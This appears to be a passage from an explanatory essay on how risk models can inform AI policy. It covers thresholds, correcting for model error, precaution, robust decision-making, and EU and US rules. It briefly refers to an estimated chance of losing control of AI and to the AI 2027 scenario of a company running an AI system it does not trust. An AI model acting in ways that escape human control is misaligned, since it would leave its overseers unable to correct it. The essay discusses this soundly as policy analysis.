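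In the power plant example, once AI has raised the chance of entry to 50%, the leaky network setting predicts 0.5 shutdowns a year and the fragile plant setting predicts 2.5. Suppose each shutdown costs $1 million and an upgrade that prevents them all costs $1.2 million a year. An owner who finds the settings equally likely expects to lose $1.5 million a year without the upgrade, and so buys it. If logging break-ins could show the owner which setting was right, the owner would buy the upgrade only for the fragile plant, and the expected cost would fall from $1.2 million to $850,000 a year. The logs are therefore worth up to $350,000 a year.

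An owner who was 90% sure the network was leaky would still gain $130,000 a year from the measurements. Measuring something can be worthwhile even when the probabilities contain large errors, so the model only has to show that the unknown quantity could change a decision.

Few people object to this use. Oreskes and her coauthors considered it one of the main reasons to have models, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept even extinction forecasts as an academic exercise. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model can expose gaps in the evidence before anyone assigns numbers. But it won't reveal factors the builders left out, such as the defenders' response, which is missing from the nine cyberattack models.

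### Ranking safeguards

A ranking of safeguards against one kind of attack can be right even if the baseline is badly wrong, because the baseline cancels out when the safeguards are compared. Jackson and colleagues think that estimates of direction, or lower bounds, may be good enough for setting such priorities. The Reactor Safety Study gives this some support, since its ranking of accidents held up better than its total. Before spending much money, a government should also check that the ranking holds in a model where attackers and defenders respond to each other, and test the top-ranked safeguard in a trial.

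Comparing safeguards against different dangers is much harder. Suppose one programme would halve the damage from AI-assisted ransomware, which a model estimates at $100 million a year. Another would halve the damage from AI-assisted epidemics, which models estimate at $40 million to $4 billion a year. The first would save $50 million a year, and the second between $20 million and $2 billion. The baselines no longer cancel, so the ranking depends on the total damage from epidemics, which the models estimate least reliably.

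Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see a shared unit, such as expected deaths, as a way to allocate safety spending consistently across dangers. They insist on absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A shared unit works only if the estimates for each danger are of similar quality. Otherwise, an official who distrusts wide ranges will keep funding work on ransomware because better records make its estimates narrower.

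### Setting a limit

Besides a risk threshold, regulators can set two less direct limits. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk", its term for the most serious kind. A capability threshold describes what an AI system can do.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three, because they concern the harm itself, but also the hardest to apply. They therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and act mainly on tests of those capabilities. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator,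 or run more tests, but would not automatically have to stop a release. If estimates become more reliable, decisions can rely on them more.

An invented example shows why they are cautious. A regulator allows an AI system to add at most $10 million a year to the damage from one type of cyberattack:

| Longest hacking task the AI can do | Extra damage in the model | If the truth is twice as high | If the truth is half as high |
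| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| One day | $6 million | $12 million | $3 million |
| One week | $18 million | $36 million | $9 million |

According to the model, developers need safeguards once AI can do week-long tasks. If the true damage is twice the model's figure, they need safeguards once AI can do day-long tasks, and if it is half that figure, they don't need safeguards at any level in the table. Few AI risk models can be shown to be accurate within a factor of two.

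Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. If current models give lower bounds, as many at their workshop thought, an estimate above the threshold is good evidence that a system is too dangerous, but an estimate below it is no evidence that the system is safe. Today's models are therefore better suited to triggering extra scrutiny than to clearing a system for release.

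No model can determine what the risk limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which range from one in a million to one in 100 billion depending on industry and country. The limits differ by a factor of 100,000 even though most of the regulators had far better data than anyone has on AI.

They also warn that a threshold set in advance stops a company from seeing an estimate and then deciding it is acceptable, but gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. One of their remedies is to have different people estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single person controls the total. But people who work separately may each give an average probability for their own stage, which understates the risk when the stages share a cause. To avoid this, each person would need to know what to assume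 about the earlier stages.

AI developers have mostly set their own thresholds without using probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), whose lead author also led the workshop paper, reviews their published thresholds for cyberattacks. Many relied on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few were more precise. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of doubling attackers' productivity, but OpenAI later dropped it.

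Many of the frameworks also compared a new AI system with existing ones instead of with a world without AI. If each new system is 5% riskier than the last, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher. The review recommends Bayesian networks that track several indicators and update the probability of crossing a limit. These would make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they would still need the scarce data and expert judgements that limit the existing models.

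### When the model itself may be wrong

Some safety limits involve probabilities of one in a million or less. At that level, the chance of a mistake in the model can matter more than the risk it calculates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a correction for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

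A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a million, the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds 0.99 in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is wrong adds 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the chance of error.

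With the same 1% and one in a thousand, other estimates change as follows:

| Estimate from the model | Corrected estimate | Share due to the chance of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.9% | 0.01% |

Lowering the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes the corrected figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal analysis, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference on catastrophic risks, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small.

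A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety argument that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State had less than a two in a billion chance per year of turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

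Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, may be very small.

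Ord and colleagues answer two objections to the correction. The first is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The second is that some chance of error always remains. They reply that independent arguments reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. In the example, this cuts the part of the risk that comes from error from 10 in a million to 0.1 in a million.

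Most published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are large enough that the correction can either raise or lower them. Take the bowtie model's 12.8% chance of losing control of AI, and suppose the model has a 50% chance of being badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 1%, the corrected figure is 6.9%, and if it is 30%, the corrected figure is 21.4%. The result depends mostly on the risk someone would estimate without the model. The correction is therefore most useful against claims that an AI system is extremely safe. A developer who claims a one-in-a-million risk should have to offer several independent arguments, because a single model can't support that figure, however carefully its builders did the arithmetic.

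### Costly and irreversible measures

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new AI model, the numbers that let anyone run it. Publication would be irreversible. It would bring benefits worth $600 million but might help someone do $100 billion of damage. One risk model gives a 1% chance of that damage and another gives 0.01%, and officials find the two models equally plausible. They could order a delay for testing, which would reduce the benefits by $100 million.

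Expected-value reasoning weighs each outcome by its probability:

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Publish now | $95 million |
| Delay, if tests will show which risk model is right | $245 million |
| Delay, if tests will show nothing | $0 |

In the second row, officials allow publication if the risk turns out to be low and block it if the risk is high. In the third row, the remaining benefits of $500 million are slightly below the expected damage of $505 million, so officials never allow publication, which forfeits the benefits. On this reasoning, a delay is worthwhile only if someone can learn from it.

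A precautionary rule would put the burden on the developer to show that the risk is low, and would require the delay in both cases. Its advantage is that officials don't have to decide how likely each risk model is to be right, a judgement on which expected-value reasoning depends heavily. With informative tests, expected-value reasoning favours delay if officials give the high-risk model more than a 20% chance of being right, and immediate publication if they give it less. Officials have no record of catastrophes from which to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%.

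*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a form of precaution in which the probability needed to justify action falls as the possible disaster gets larger. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it in 1986 despite engineers' warnings. Like people warning about AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to cite. It argues that when a choice can't be avoided, decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

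One worry is that anyone could then stop any project by describing a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor consider those same probabilities too unreliable to justify restricting people's freedom. The Challenger comparison is also limited, because the engineers were worried about specific parts, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and had seen signs of damage to them on earlier flights. Delaying the launch would also have done little harm compared with losing the crew.

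For a costly measure, evidence about how the harm would happen should count for more than the size of the estimated risk. A government has a good case if experiments or incidents support the main steps leading to the harm, if the measure still looks worthwhile when the model uses inputs that the measure's critics accept, and if officials can lift it when the evidence changes. A six-month delay with a testing plan needs much less evidence than a permanent ban. Defenders of precaution will object that this standard may be met too late if a danger gives no warning. They may be right, but then the argument for acting rests on a judgement about how much caution society wants, and a minister should present it that way.

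### Policies that work under several models

Officials who can't agree on probabilities can look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever model is right. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed this approach, called robust decision-making. Analysts test a proposed policy in many models, or many versions of one model, and identify the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to address those failures and test it again.

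One common measure of failure is regret, the difference between a policy's cost and the cost of the best available policy under the same model. Here is an invented choice about AI-assisted cyberattack, with costs that include both the policy and the remaining damage, in millions of dollars a year:

| Policy | AI helps attackers little | AI helps a lot, but defenders adapt | AI helps a lot and defenders don't adapt | Largest regret |
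| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 60 | 200 | 125 |
| Fund companies' defences | 22 | 45 | 90 | 15 |
| Restrict access to AI | 58 | 65 | 75 | 48 |

Funding defences is the best policy under only one of the three models, but it is close to the best under the other two. It also has the lowest expected cost unless someone is more than 55% sure of the first model or more than 57% sure of the third. People with quite different beliefs about AI could therefore still agree to fund defences.

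The result still depends on which models analysts include. If they add a fourth, in which unrestricted AI causes $10 billion of damage and restrictions prevent it, the largest regret for funding defences rises to nearly $10 billion and restricting access looks best. Robust decision-making reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. When no strategy works in every scenario, planners still have to judge which scenarios are more likely, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out.

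Written scenarios can take the place of equations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for testing policies, ranging from a new slump in AI to an explosion in its abilities. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* instead proposes that supporters of a policy test it by writing a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the story has a reason to act differently.

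The group tried this on its own plan for a pause in AI development agreed between the United States and China. In the story, the two governments needed technology to check each other's compliance, and much of it did not exist. The group went back and added an urgent programme to develop it, which also changed what the group wanted governments to do now. These changes improved the policy without depending on any probability.

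Their second example is less convincing. They take the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company must either keep using an AI system it doesn't trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival, and ask how legal liability would help. It would not help much, but it might work well against careless releases that let criminals attack hospitals. A single scenario can't show how much each danger matters. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says the test suits grand plans better than modest measures.

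It also warns that people tend to overrate the likelihood of a story they have imagined in detail. It compares a policy's success story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should require before awarding a contract but which does not by itself show that the builder deserves it. Failing to write a plausible success story is a good reason to rethink a policy, but a plausible story is not enough to justify adopting one.

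### What the law asks for

Governments have begun to require risk assessments without saying what makes a risk model acceptable. The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it commit to analysing each systemic risk by gathering background information, testing the AI model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the AI model after release. The code is voluntary, but it offers one way to comply with the AI Act, whose duties are binding. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that AI models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

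Under the code, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must also estimate when it will have an AI model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code requires "state of the art" methods but never defines them.

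The code also endorses precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. In practice, this means companies should consider current trends in AI development when they identify risks, a much weaker requirement than halting work until someone proves it safe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must publish how they set and assess thresholds for such risks and what they do to reduce the risks. They choose their own thresholds and can define them by capability, without using probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* therefore overstates the law when it describes it as requiring measurable thresholds that automatically trigger safeguards.

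New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Neither state's law sets a standard for how accurate a risk model must be. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois, can bring in an outside reviewer, but the auditor needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own framework, the company could pass by faithfully following a poor risk model.

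Nobody knows which modeling methods work best, and a law that named one in 2025 could have locked in the assumptions of that year's models. But a law that leaves the method open also lets a company choose one that gives a favorable answer. A regulator could leave the method open and still require companies to publish a sensitivity analysis, list what the model leaves out, and give the model to outsiders who can rerun it.

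### Who builds the model and who checks it

Banks have long had rules of this kind, because a bad model can bankrupt them. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for validation by people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. These validators were to examine the model's theory and assumptions, monitor its performance, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also needed enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. All of this is possible for models of AI catastrophe except comparing the overall predictions with what happened, and that comparison can still be made for components such as the success rate of novices in a laboratory.

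The UK government's equivalent is the Aqua Book, which the Treasury first published in 2015. It followed a review of government models that began after the Department for Transport found serious mistakes in its calculations for a major rail contract and cancelled the contract in 2012. The Aqua Book gives separate responsibilities to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the person who checks it, and it calls for more checking when the stakes are higher. The commissioner has to say what decision the analysis is for, and the analyst has to explain how uncertain the results are, so a minister should not receive a figure such as 12.8% without that explanation.

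Participants at the workshop wanted a similar separation for AI. Some thought that developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would challenge with their own information. An organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Jackson and colleagues also list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. Random assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but so few people are qualified that most may already have worked for someone in the industry.

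Publishing everything could help attackers, since a good model of a biological attack shows which steps are hardest and what would make them easier. The workshop therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. But a model that only ten people may read will get much less scrutiny. Outsiders found the errors in *AI 2027* because anyone could run the code. Dangerous details justify keeping some inputs to a biological model secret, but they hardly justify withholding the equations of an economic growth model or a forecast of when AI will automate coding.

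Someone also has to keep the model up to date. The European Commission's code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have good reason to think a framework no longer works, for example after a serious incident or near miss. This combines a fixed schedule with the evidence-based triggers that most workshop participants preferred. But the requirement applies to the company's whole framework, so a regulator would have to ask separately whether anyone had revised the risk model inside it.

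Workshop participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would compare independent models and report where they agree. Jackson and colleagues caution that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI companies and the governments that host them would have similar reasons to push for low estimates. A smaller expert body could work faster and might resist some of that pressure, but it might struggle to win public trust or obtain the companies' data.
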